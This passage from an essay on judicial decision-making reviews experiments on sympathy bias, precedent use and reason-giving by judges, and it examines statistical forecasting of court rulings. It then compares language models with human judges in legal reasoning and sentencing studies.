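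It is also unclear what the judges were thinking. Some may have known that they disliked the Serb and not said so, while others may not have noticed their dislike. Sympathy may also have affected how judges assessed the legal question. A judge who felt for the Croat may have found the argument for requiring specific direction more convincing, and reversed for that reason. The reason she gave would then be an operative reason, since she would have upheld the conviction without it. Her opinion would be incomplete because it left out her sympathy, but it would not be a rationalization in the full sense. Silveira's case of the lazy husband is similar.

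Sympathy also affected judges in much simpler cases. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) tested whether more than 1,800 American judges could set aside their feelings about litigants, as judicial oaths require. In one experiment, a man had pasted a false visa into his own passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forgery under the statute. Some read that he was a hired killer, others that he was a father trying to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment. His motive had no bearing on what the statute meant, but judges were more likely to find forgery when he was the killer. When the meaning of a word is disputed, a judge has room to reach the result she prefers and can justify it in an opinion that discusses only the word.

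In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019), John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li used experiments with real judges to study the legal techniques that support a biased result. A judge in the invented bail case could support a biased result by doubting that the hospital letter is genuine, reading "unlikely to return" broadly, or accepting everything the defence says but giving the missed dates more weight. Each choice would look like ordinary legal work, and an appeal court would find the last one hardest to overturn.

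### Precedents that judges used and did not cite

An opinion can also leave out a legitimate legal influence. China's Supreme People's Court has told judges not to cite earlier rulings as the basis for their judgments, apart from a small set of official Guiding Cases. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong, more than half said earlier cases barely influenced them.

Liu and colleagues gave 48 Chinese judges the war crimes appeal and added a third possible precedent, which strongly favoured the defendant. This precedent was the real tribunal's decision to acquit the officer on whom the case was based, with his name, army and some other facts changed. The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction in each version.

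| Defendant | Precedent weakly against him | Precedent weakly for him | Precedent strongly for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic Serb | 9 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Sympathetic Croat | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Both | 18 of 21 (86%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The strong precedent cut the share of convictions upheld by more than half. The judges spent about three minutes on the precedent and less than one on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first. Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned it in their reasons, of whom eight said they followed it and six said they would not. Among the 34 who never mentioned it, the precedent had almost the same effect on the result.

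The bottom row obscures a possible interaction between the precedent and the defendant. Most of the judges given the strong precedent and the Croat defendant reversed his conviction, but three of the four given the same precedent and the Serb defendant upheld his. Perhaps the precedent gave judges a legal basis for a reversal they already favored out of sympathy, and they used it less when they disliked the defendant. Ten judges are far too few to establish this, and the overall gap between the two defendants, 87% against 64%, could also be due to chance.

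These omissions don't show that the judges deceived themselves. They were used to a system that discourages them from mentioning earlier cases, and many probably knew what they had relied on. But the omissions affect the losing side in much the same way as self-deception would, because a lawyer who sees only the statute cited in the judgment has no reason to argue that the precedent concerned a different kind of officer. Some Chinese lawyers have adapted by giving judges earlier rulings anyway, and one described changing a judge's mind with five of them.

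A larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), has since cast doubt on the Chinese result. It gave the war crimes appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, including China and the United States, and again included a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. It found no precedent effect, and no difference between common-law countries and the others. With about 100 judges for each precedent, a fall of more than 40 points would have been hard to miss. The 2019 finding may have been due to chance, or Chinese judges may really be unusual. The written reasons did vary between countries, which suggests that how judges justify a ruling depends partly on local custom.

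### Experiments that found less bias

The sympathy effect has not appeared in every study either. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied which law applied, whether it was a precise rule or a looser standard, and how sympathetic the parties were. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick out a striking comparison afterward. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law did or that rules restrained judges more than standards did.

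This result doesn't support the realist view that sympathy is the hidden cause of rulings, but changing the law also made little difference, which is a problem for defenders of legal reasoning. With only 61 judges, though, chance can produce gaps of about 25 percentage points between two halves of the group. The study would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the war crimes appeal, but it could easily have missed one of 10 or 15 points. Judges may also feel less strongly about the parties to a car accident than about a man accused of helping with mass murder.

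*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, provides better evidence that legal training protects judges. The researchers gave short problems about the meaning of statutes to 253 judges, as well as lawyers, law students and members of the public. One problem asked whether people who had left reusable water containers in the desert were littering. Some participants read that the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for workers building a border fence.

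Members of the public divided on the legal questions according to their cultural and political values, but judges and lawyers did not. The same judges divided much as the public did when Kahan's team asked them about climate change and legalising marijuana, so they were not simply more moderate people. The results suggest that "situation sense", Llewellyn's phrase for the trained sense of what a type of case calls for, protects judges from this division on legal questions but not on others. Law students were nearly as divided as the public, which suggests that the protection takes time to acquire.

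*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the opposite result from another experiment, which gave 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools the same task. The students followed the law rather than their sympathies, and the judges did the reverse. This is evidence against the idea that experience teaches judges to resist bias.

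The two findings are easier to reconcile if experience affects political loyalty and sympathy differently. Kahan's team tested whether judges with opposing values disagreed. If liberal and conservative judges all felt more warmly towards the Croat, they could agree with one another and still treat him more leniently. Experienced judges may also have more confidence in their sense of a fair result, and so study the papers less closely than a student who expects a grade. Nobody has tested this explanation.

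Kahan's result also seems to conflict with the 12-point gap between Democratic and Republican appointees, probably partly because the studies used different kinds of cases. The appeals in Sunstein's comparison came from disputed areas in which both sides thought they had a chance, while Kahan's problems may have had an answer that most experienced lawyers recognised. Doctrine leaves judges more room to disagree in cases like Sunstein's, as Wald's experience also suggests.

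### What these experiments leave out

The judges in the war crimes appeal had less than an hour to work with an unfamiliar body of law. Spamann and his colleagues chose that law so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. A judge who has applied the bail rules for ten years may have hunches that the rules produced, as Frank and Hart both allowed. A judge without such experience may rely on sympathy instead, so the experiment could overstate how much sympathy affects judges' ordinary work.

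Most of the restraints on published opinions were also missing. The Chinese judges took part anonymously, and none of the judges had a real defendant to send to prison. No colleague could refuse to join the opinion, no losing party could appeal, and no later court would hold the judge to her reasons. The judges chose a result and then typed a few points in support of it, so they had little chance to discover that they couldn't justify it in a full opinion. Whether a duty to write out reasons would have changed the rulings is a question for separate experiments. The results therefore show how judges respond to a case when little restrains them, but don't measure how much bias remains in a judgment that three judges have signed.

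The experiments are more informative about disclosure. Reasons typed for researchers, by judges who had no appeal to worry about, should, if anything, be franker than reasons written for the public. Yet none of the American judges mentioned the defendant's characteristics in their reasons. Publicity might make a judge more careful about her result, but it is unlikely to make her admit that she disliked the defendant. Real opinions are much longer, though, and may reveal more through the facts the judge chooses to stress.

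A well-run experiment can show what caused a difference between groups of judges, but not why any one judge ruled as they did. Of the ten Chinese judges who received the strong precedent, six reversed the conviction. About 16% of judges who received the weaker precedents reversed, so one or two of the six would probably have done so anyway. The strong precedent seems to have changed the decisions of the other four or five, but we can't tell from the data which judges those were, and asking them would only produce more stated reasons. Researchers now use the same design on language models, which they can rerun with one detail changed to compare both the answers and the explanations.

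## Whether having to give reasons changes the decision

The judges in the war crimes experiment typed their reasons after choosing a result, so writing them could not affect the decision. In September 2016, Liu tried the opposite order with 145 judges taking courses at a judicial college in Hangzhou, China. Some had to write out reasons before deciding a case, and others could decide at once.

### The robbed official

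In the case Liu used, robbers smashed the windows of a woman's car at dawn and took a handbag containing 80,360 yuan. They joined a third man on his motorcycle. She drove after them to get the money back and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence, which meant an acquittal, or excessive self-defence, which meant a conviction for manslaughter. Half of the judges also read that the woman was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected this one.

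Liu divided the judges who knew about the bribe into three groups, and did the same with those who did not. The table shows the average sentence in years.

| Procedure | Told of the bribe | Not told | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided at once | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Among judges who decided at once, those who knew about the bribe gave the woman sentences nearly three times as long on average. These averages appear to count an acquittal as zero. If so, the judges who convicted her gave an average of about 2.9 years if they knew about the bribe and 1.3 if they did not. Knowing about the bribe made less difference to the verdict. About 71% of the judges who knew convicted her, compared with 56% of those who did not. With only about 25 judges in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

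Among judges who wrote reasons first, the gap in sentences fell to about four months. Most of the change came from the judges who knew about the bribe, so writing doesn't seem to have made judges more lenient in general.

The gap was statistically significant only for judges who decided at once, but to show that writing first helped, the gaps in the two groups must differ by more than chance would explain. They differ by 0.96 years, with a margin of error of slightly more than a year either way, so writing may have removed the whole effect of the bribe or none of it. The difference is significant at the loose 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

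These figures come from Liu's 2016 dissertation. The journal version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), also reports the writing and waiting experiments, but its third study is about judges who delegate the writing. Both abstracts describe the judges who wrote first as "significantly less affected" by the irrelevant fact, which is a generous description of the dissertation's result.

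At the end of the session, 128 of the judges said how often their feelings about litigants influenced their decisions in practice. Almost three-quarters answered "never" or "only in extreme circumstances", but the judges' sentences suggest that some of these answers were wrong.

### Whether the writing or the wait does the work

The judges who had to wait a minute without writing had almost the same gap between their sentences as the judges who wrote. Liu cautiously infers that writing reduces bias by making judges deliberate. If this is right, it weakens part of the case for published reasons. Posner and Oldfather thought that judges discover bad arguments by seeing them on the page, but the judges who only waited had no written argument to examine.

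The experiment was too small to show that writing and waiting are equally effective. The verdicts also fit the inference less well than the sentences the judges gave. Waiting left the gap in convictions almost unchanged, at 14 percentage points, but the gap disappeared among judges who wrote first. Any of these differences could be due to chance, and the study would probably have missed it if writing were much better than waiting, or somewhat worse.

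The writing task also differed from an ordinary judgment because Liu asked the judges for both reasons that might justify an acquittal and reasons that might justify a conviction. A judge writing an ordinary judgment has to answer the losing side's arguments, but she doesn't have to draft the best case for the other result before she decides. Liu's procedure resembles a known remedy for bias. In an experiment that Liu cites, car experts who talked through opposing reasons were less influenced by an arbitrary starting figure when they valued a car. In the invented bail case, the procedure would require the judge to write out the case for release before she could refuse it. We can't tell how much of the effect would remain if she had to write only the case for refusal.

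Liu also ran what the paper calls a placebo test, to check that writing did not make judges ignore everything about the defendant. The judges read about a waiter who stole 23,172 yuan from his co-workers after his employer had not paid him for three months. Half of them also read that he had recently left prison for an earlier theft, and Chinese law calls for a longer sentence in such cases. The earlier conviction added 1.05 years to the sentence when judges decided at once, about a year when they wrote first, and 0.85 years when they waited.

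So writing appears to have reduced the influence of the bribe but not that of the criminal record, as a good procedure should. But the margin of error in the theft case is also about a year, so writing could have weakened the influence of the record, a legitimate factor, nearly as much as it seemed to weaken that of the bribe. The writing tasks also differed. In the theft case, Liu asked judges only to explain why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate.

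That difference in the tasks may also partly explain the changes in the judges' confidence. In the case of the robbed official, judges who decided at once were 72% confident, compared with 64% for those who wrote first and 66% for those who waited. In the theft case, writing raised confidence from 70% to 76%, and waiting made no difference. Liu's explanation is that thinking about the official's case brought the judges' reasoning into conflict with their first emotional reaction, while the theft case contained no such conflict. But people who have just argued both sides may well feel less sure than those who have argued only for their own answer.

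The wording of the task can't explain why waiting also lowered confidence in the official's case. But that fall was small, and whether a chase counts as self-defence may be a harder question than how long to imprison a thief. Liu's explanation also implies that confidence should have fallen mainly among the judges who knew about the bribe, but the published averages combine them with the judges who didn't know.

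### Reasons before the verdict or after it

In May 2016, Liu had run a separate set of experiments with other judges at the same college. In one experiment, all the judges wrote reasons and only the order of reasons and verdict varied, so it gives the clearest evidence that the order matters.

Judges were asked to decide a case in which a poor man, taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle after her waters broke, hit another man, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the rider to pay for all of the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Of the 44 judges who gave a verdict before their reasons, 14 ordered full payment, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote their reasons first. The average award was about 138,000 yuan in the first group and 183,000 in the second.

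The share of judges who ordered full payment rose by 33 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a rise, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 points. Even at 12 points, about one rider in eight would have to pay the full amount because of the order in which a judge filled in two pages.

Judges who wrote their reasons after deciding were also more confident than those who wrote first, at 69% against 56%. Liu suggests that they committed themselves to a verdict and then argued themselves into it. That would be worrying for courts, because writing reasons for a settled decision would make a judge surer of it without testing it. But the experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so the difference could equally be because writing first made judges less confident.

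Liu's judges either wrote their reasons before deciding or recorded a verdict before writing. Neither order quite matches what happens in court, because none of the judges had a draft decision that they could take back. The experiments therefore don't test Wald and Rubin's report that judges drop a result that "won't write".

### A legal frame of mind

Liu also tested whether legal formality other than giving reasons would influence judges. In one case, a man had left his estate to his mistress instead of the wife who had nursed him. Before deciding whether the will was valid, some judges had to define a difficult term from German property law that had nothing to do with the case. Of these judges, 27 of 40 upheld the will, compared with 17 of the 37 who did not have to define anything. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, some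 of the benefit of writing reasons may come from getting judges to think like lawyers, regardless of what they write.

Another experiment used a case about a businessman who was kidnapped with his nephew and killed an innocent person to save them both. Some judges read, in plain language, the argument that the law should not blame a man who could not fairly have been expected to act otherwise. Others read the same argument with its technical name added. Acquittals rose from 12 of 39 judges in the first group to 24 of 43 in the second. Liu acknowledges that the added phrases may also have made the defence sound stronger, so this result is harder to attribute to formality.

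Publicity had no detectable effect. In the last of these experiments, judges decided a case in which a man had drowned while rescuing a boy, and his insurer refused to pay because the policy excluded dangers he had brought on himself. Some judges were told that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasons, and 16 of these 25 judges awarded the full sum. So did 18 of the 29 judges who were told nothing about readers.

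This is a weak test of the claim that an audience restrains judges. The students would not know which judge had written what, and as Liu says, the judges had nothing at stake except perhaps their collective pride. A judge who signs her opinion and expects an appeal has more to lose. Still, these experiments support an effect of writing but not an effect of readers.

### Where reasons made little difference

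A pilot study in Sweden tested the two-sided version of reason-giving on more judges and found a much smaller effect. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) wrote to all 667 professional judges in the country's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, whom regional parliaments elect to sit alongside the professionals. Of these, 239 professionals and 372 lay judges replied.

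In the questionnaire, a witness to an assault outside a cinema in Malmö had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences. The judges had to say how far this damaged his credibility, and some first had to write down reasons why it might matter and why it might not. Among professional judges, 79% of those who had to write reasons said the conviction was irrelevant, compared with 76% of those who did not. Seven of the 143 professionals who did not write reasons thought the conviction counted clearly or strongly against the witness, compared with none of the 96 who did. Writing reasons made no visible difference among lay judges.

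Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that writing helped the professionals, which they call weak evidence. They also calculated that confirming an effect as small as the one they found across the whole sample would take about 13 million participants.

Writing reasons could correct little here, since most of the judges already ignored the conviction. The groups may also have differed from the start. Fewer professionals returned the longer questionnaire, perhaps because busy judges gave up on it, and the researchers excluded anyone in the writing group who gave no reasons. A case that provoked stronger feelings might have produced a larger effect, as Liu's did. But the Swedish result suggests that giving reasons may have very little effect in the many cases where judges are not much tempted to decide wrongly.

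It may also work against some biases and not others. US law requires federal agencies to give reasons for their regulations, and presidents of both parties have required them to compare the costs and benefits of major ones. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tried simplified versions of both procedures on a nationally representative sample of citizens. They tested three biases:

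- People take more risks when a choice is described as avoiding losses than when it is described as making gains.
- People favour a policy because their own party proposed it.
- People pay too little attention to how large the costs and benefits are.

Giving reasons clearly reduced only people's neglect of size. It had almost no effect on party loyalty, while cost-benefit analysis significantly reduced people's support for policies from their own party. This reduction seems to have come from attempting the analysis, whether or not people did it correctly. Cost-benefit analysis did relatively little to reduce the effect of wording unless people also gave reasons.

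Chen and Libgober suggest that giving reasons works about as well as cost-benefit analysis against biases that come from a quick emotional reaction, but less well against biases that distort how people weigh evidence. For example, a person can easily write a page in favour of her party's policy, because her loyalty has already made the arguments for it look good. Their explanation would fit Liu's results, since the bribe and the wife in labour both appeal to the emotions. It would also help explain why Democratic and Republican appointees on the US appeals courts vote differently even though they routinely explain themselves in writing. However, Chen and Libgober fitted this explanation to their results and have not yet tested it on new ones. Their participants were also not judges, and Spamann and Klöhn found that even law students can respond to a case in the opposite way to judges.

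### Whether keeping to the rule is an improvement

Liu's official should not have received a longer sentence because of her bribe, so any procedure that shortened it was an improvement. The motorcycle case is less clear, because many people would think the rider deserved some mercy.

In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments on hard cases of this kind, where a formal rule conflicts with fairness in the particular case. According to a summary of the research in Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, people who had to justify their decisions in writing took a more formalistic approach and relied less on their sense of fairness. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect. In Liu's motorcycle case, writing first also moved judges from sympathy towards the rule.

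A good argument for the rule in the motorcycle case is that if the judge reduces the payment, the injured man has to bear the rest of a loss he did nothing to cause. The story about the pregnant wife draws attention to the rider's needs, and a judge who has to give written reasons for the award may be more likely to remember the injured man's. Departures from a rule can also spread to other cases. Katz and Zamir tested whether a court that departs from a rule in a hard case will then do the same in an easy one, where fairness is not a reason to do so.

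But a rule can be badly drafted, or fail to foresee a case. Suppose the law in the invented bail case requires judges to refuse bail after two missed hearings, unless the defendant himself was ill. One man missed his second hearing because his daughter was dying. A judge who decides at once might release him. If she has to write her reasons first, she may find that she has no lawful ground for release and send him to jail. Having to write reasons might also have stopped her from releasing another man because he came from a respectable neighbourhood.

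Suppose judges who decide at once would break this rule for 20 of every 100 defendants, ten because of a real hardship that the rule overlooks and ten because the judge liked them. If writing reasons prevents half of each group of exceptions, five defendants lose an undeserved favour and another five go to jail when they arguably should not. An experiment that measures only agreement with the rule would count all ten changes as improvements.

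Measuring careful thought instead of obedience has the same problem. Liu expected careful judges to order full payment from the motorcyclist, because the law required it, but to acquit the kidnapped businessman, because his crime had saved two lives. Chinese law did not clearly recognise his defence, so another researcher might have counted conviction as the more careful answer.

The Bar-Ilan summary also describes a way to reduce the influence of sympathy without requiring reasons. In one study, instructing judges to follow the plain meaning of a text significantly reduced the effect of sympathy on how they interpreted it. The instruction has the same drawback as writing reasons, since the plain meaning of the bail rule would keep the dying girl's father in jail.

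A procedure can also improve decisions without explaining them. Liu proposes that jurors write down their reasons before they discuss a case, and that these reasons never be published. A defendant might get a fairer verdict that way and still not know why he lost.

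## What accurate prediction of rulings shows about judges' reasons

Llewellyn hoped that lawyers could predict rulings from regularities in what courts do, without relying on the rules that courts state. Computers can now do some of this. But predicting most of a court's rulings without using the court's reasons does not by itself show that the reasons had no effect on the rulings, or that the judges were influenced by whatever the program used.

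The inference fails even for a court that follows the law perfectly. Suppose the judge in the invented bail case refuses bail to everyone who has missed two hearings and releases everyone else. She decides 1,000 cases, 500 from a distant suburb with no direct bus to the court and 500 from the streets around it. Two hearings were missed by 400 of the defendants from the suburb and 100 of those from near the court. A program given only postcodes can predict refusal for everyone from the suburb and release for everyone else, and it will be right 800 times, although the judge never looked at an address. The postcode predicts her rulings only because defendants from the suburb were more likely to have missed two hearings.

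To find out whether the address mattered, we would have to compare defendants with the same attendance record. Here, those defendants all get the same result wherever they live. If the suburban defendants did worse than others with the same record, that would be some evidence of bias, though the groups might also differ in something that judges may lawfully consider but nobody had recorded.

When a program predicts rulings in new cases clearly better than guessing, the rulings follow a pattern that people can use without reading the published reasons. The pattern may come from legal grounds, extralegal factors or both. A lawyer deciding whether to settle may not care which it is, but a client who has already lost probably will.

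### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, Ruger and colleagues (2004) compared how well a statistical model and legal experts predicted the Supreme Court's rulings in its 2002 term. They built the model from 628 earlier rulings by the same nine justices. It used six facts about each case, including which court the case came from, what kind of party was appealing, and whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative. The experts could use anything they knew about the law or the justices. The model predicted 75% of the 68 outcomes correctly, and the experts 59%. Both predicted roughly two-thirds of the individual justices' votes correctly.

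Those figures should be compared with a simple baseline. In a typical term the Court reverses about two-thirds of the rulings it reviews, so someone who guessed "reverse" every time could expect to beat the experts too. That guess uses no legal information, but it works partly because justices tend to choose cases in which they suspect that the lower court got the law wrong. A forecast without legal content can therefore still depend on a legal judgment that the justices made months earlier.

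Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, extended the method to about 28,000 rulings from 1816 to 2015. Using only information available before each decision, their program was right about 70% of the time. Over the last century of that period, it beat the best simple guessing strategy by nearly five percentage points. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, point out that the program's inputs, such as the date and the lower court, have nothing to do with the merits of a case. The program therefore can't explain a forecast in legal terms. Its lead of nearly five points over simple guessing is also far too small to show that legal argument made no difference.

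### Facts written after the decision

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras and colleagues (2016) trained a program on the wording of 584 of the court's judgments to predict whether it had found a violation. The program was right 79% of the time on average. Guessing would have scored 50%, because the court had found a violation in half of the cases. The facts of the case were the best predictor of the result. Aletras and colleagues considered this consistent with legal realism because judges seemed to be responding to the facts.

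But the court writes that statement of facts itself, as part of the judgment. Suppose a prisoner complains that guards beat him. The judgment may describe his bruises for a page if the judges have decided that he is right, or mention that he waited three weeks to see a doctor if they have decided against him. A program that counts words can detect the difference. Machine-learning researchers call this a *leak*, because the input contains information about the answer. Where judges slant the facts, as Wald warned they can, a program that reads the facts section is reading part of the court's published reasons, so its success can't show that those reasons played no part in the decision. The Supreme Court studies avoided this problem by using facts on record before the ruling.

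In *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) predicted the court's decisions with an average accuracy of 75% across nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when they trained the program on earlier years and tested it on later ones, as real forecasting requires. The program was still right 65% of the time when they gave it only the judges' surnames.

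The judges' surnames reveal which country is accused, because the judge elected for that country normally sits on the panel. Some countries have many more proven violations than others, for reasons that may be entirely legal. A surname can therefore work like the postcode in the bail example, so its value for prediction supports Frank's emphasis on personality less than it seems to.

The group then turned to documents written before the judgment. When the court takes a complaint seriously, it sends the government a summary of the facts with some questions, often years before it rules. A system called JURI SAYS forecasts rulings from these summaries. Bex and Prakken put the accuracy of the Strasbourg programs, including this one, at roughly 75–80%. But when Medvedeva and colleagues compared the two tasks directly in 2021, they found that forecasting from the early summaries was much harder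 than classifying finished judgments. McBride writes of the field as a whole, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, that scores above 90% have been claimed for some systems, but those tested with an appropriate set-up usually do rather worse. Even the early summaries come from the court's own staff, who have already decided which facts seem worth asking about.

### One judge or many

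*The Judge Variable* (2025) uses prediction to test realism. It compares "specialist" models, each trained on one judge's past rulings, with a "generalist" trained on similar cases from many judges. If judges all apply the law in the same way, the generalist should predict better because it has learned from far more cases. In the French custody rulings it studied, the specialists predicted better.

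This design is more informative than a single accuracy score because it measures what knowing the judge adds to the prediction. It still can't separate the judge's effect on rulings from the caseload's. If one court serves a town where many parents work night shifts, a model trained there may learn how night shifts affect custody, which will look like learning about the judge. Random assignment would solve this. The paper calls experiments on judges impractical, although Liu, Spamann and others have persuaded hundreds of judges to take part in them.

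### What a forecast is worth to a judge

Bex and Prakken reject an argument that some supporters make for having judges consult these programs, which is that a good forecast shows what a typical colleague would decide. A program's accuracy describes how it performed on a collection of past cases. Applying it to a new case assumes that judges still decide on the same grounds, that the mix of cases hasn't changed, and that the program got its earlier answers right for the right reasons.

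Even if all of that holds, the judge has more to go on than the program's success rate. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing a ball from an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. Red is the sensible bet until you learn that the blue balls went in last and nobody shook the urn. Likewise, suppose that a program correctly predicts all of 60 clear cases and 20 of 40 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but in a hard case its forecast is no more reliable than a coin toss. The judge has to study her case to find out which kind it is, and by then, Bex and Prakken say, she may as well ignore the forecast.

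That last step seems slightly too strong. If the judge has studied a case and thinks it is clear, and the program predicts the opposite ruling, she has a reason to check her work, since the program rarely gets clear cases wrong. But the forecast still gives her nothing she could put in a judgment.

Bex and Prakken reject the common reply that doctors use programs that detect skin cancer better than they do. They argue that the doctor and the program perform the same task, and that examination under a microscope can show which diagnosis was right. A program that predicts rulings has a different task from the judge, because it predicts her decision rather than deciding the case. If she wrongly refuses bail because she dislikes an address, a program that predicted the refusal is counted as correct. And if every judge followed the program, its accuracy would rise to 100% whether or not the rulings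 it predicted were legally correct.

Bex and Prakken conclude that only a program's legal explanation could help a judge, and that its record of correct forecasts should carry no weight in her decision. They mention older programs that use legally relevant factors and can argue for their forecasts somewhat as lawyers do. Two of these reached 88% and 92% accuracy on American trade-secret cases. Such accuracy doesn't prove that the legal factors moved the judges, any more than it would for a program that used postcodes. If researchers take the factors from the court's own opinion, the scores may also be inflated because the opinion's description of the case can give away the outcome.

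### Language models in the judge's place

Forecasting programs are trained to match outcomes. Researchers have also asked language models to decide cases themselves, using the materials from experiments on human judges. The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have done this twice.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not. Spamann and Klöhn had found the reverse with federal judges. Since both precedents were weak, it is less clear that the model did better than the judges.

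Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used Klerman and Spamann's car accident case, in which 61 federal judges had to decide which of two states' laws applied. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes two versions of the case. In one, a Wyoming court had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other, a South Dakota court had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.

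GPT-5 gave the answer that the researchers counted as correct every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* also lists the scores of other models:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

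Choosing between the two laws at random would give a score of about 50%. The gap between GPT-5 and the judges is much too large to be chance. But running a model many times on versions of one accident tests it on only one legal problem, and a perfect score there is little evidence of how it would do on another. Klerman and Spamann had also published their experiment in 2022, so it may have been in the models' training data.

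A judge's departure isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who applies a loose standard may be using the discretion it gives her. But some judges also went wrong under Wyoming's fixed rule, which gives them no such discretion. Sympathy doesn't explain the departures, because neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. Some judges may have misread an unfamiliar file.

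GPT-5 always gave the official legal answer, so forecasts of these judges' rulings based on its answers would have been right about 52% of the time. In this experiment, knowing what the law required was almost useless for predicting what a judge would do. This fits the realist view, although realists would expect something else to predict the rulings better, and nobody has found out what.

### Trained on the official story

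In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner explained why models might behave this way. They learn law largely from published opinions, which present each result as what the law required, and they have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind those opinions. He calls the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them the "paradox of the official story".

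If this is right, the fact that a model follows rules is poor evidence that judges do. A realist could say that the model has learned to do what judges pretend to do. Posner also doubts the models' own explanations, as Frank doubted those of judges, because "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) warns against treating a persuasive legal text as proof that a principled process produced it. It argues that people usually accept judges' opinions as legitimate because the opinions represent careful work from the legal sources to a conclusion, but that language models have shown convincing legal prose can be written without that work. The warning is sound, and it applies to judges too. If good legal prose is possible without legal reasoning, a well-written judgment is weaker evidence of how a judge decided than readers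 used to assume.

### When the rule seems unfair

The car accident case tests whether a decision-maker can find the legal answer. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir studied cases in which the legal answer seems unfair. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions.

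The humans balanced the rule against fairness, but the models did not. When the researchers told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the rules. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little, although both affect people. The models' decisions also varied much less than the humans'.

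Two other changes to the instructions made the models somewhat less rigid: asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, and asking them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. So the models had evidently learned something about how judges depart from rules, but used little of it when asked to act as judges. Even with these changes, they stayed far more rigid than people.

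*AI and the Law* describes a related experiment on contracts. People sometimes gave up a contractual right, or shared a loss, when the other party had fallen on hard times. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

All three models in the 50,000-decision study are more than a year old, and newer ones may balance better. But the trend in the accident case gives no reason to expect this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law more strictly than the older models. Posner and Saran argue that it is a strength in judges to be willing to depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. In his lecture, Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether his audience would want students as judges. His question is a weak argument that rigidity is a defect, because rigid students may be better than judges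 at some tasks, such as working out which state's law applies to a car crash.

### Sentences close to the average

Sentencing rarely has a single correct answer, so researchers need another standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper suggests that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

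A model that is closer to the average sentence than judges usually are isn't necessarily closer to the right sentence. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years in the same case. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always gives 7 years differs from it by only one. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of 2.8. Being close to the average is good only if the average is about right, and harshness shared by most judges raises the average.

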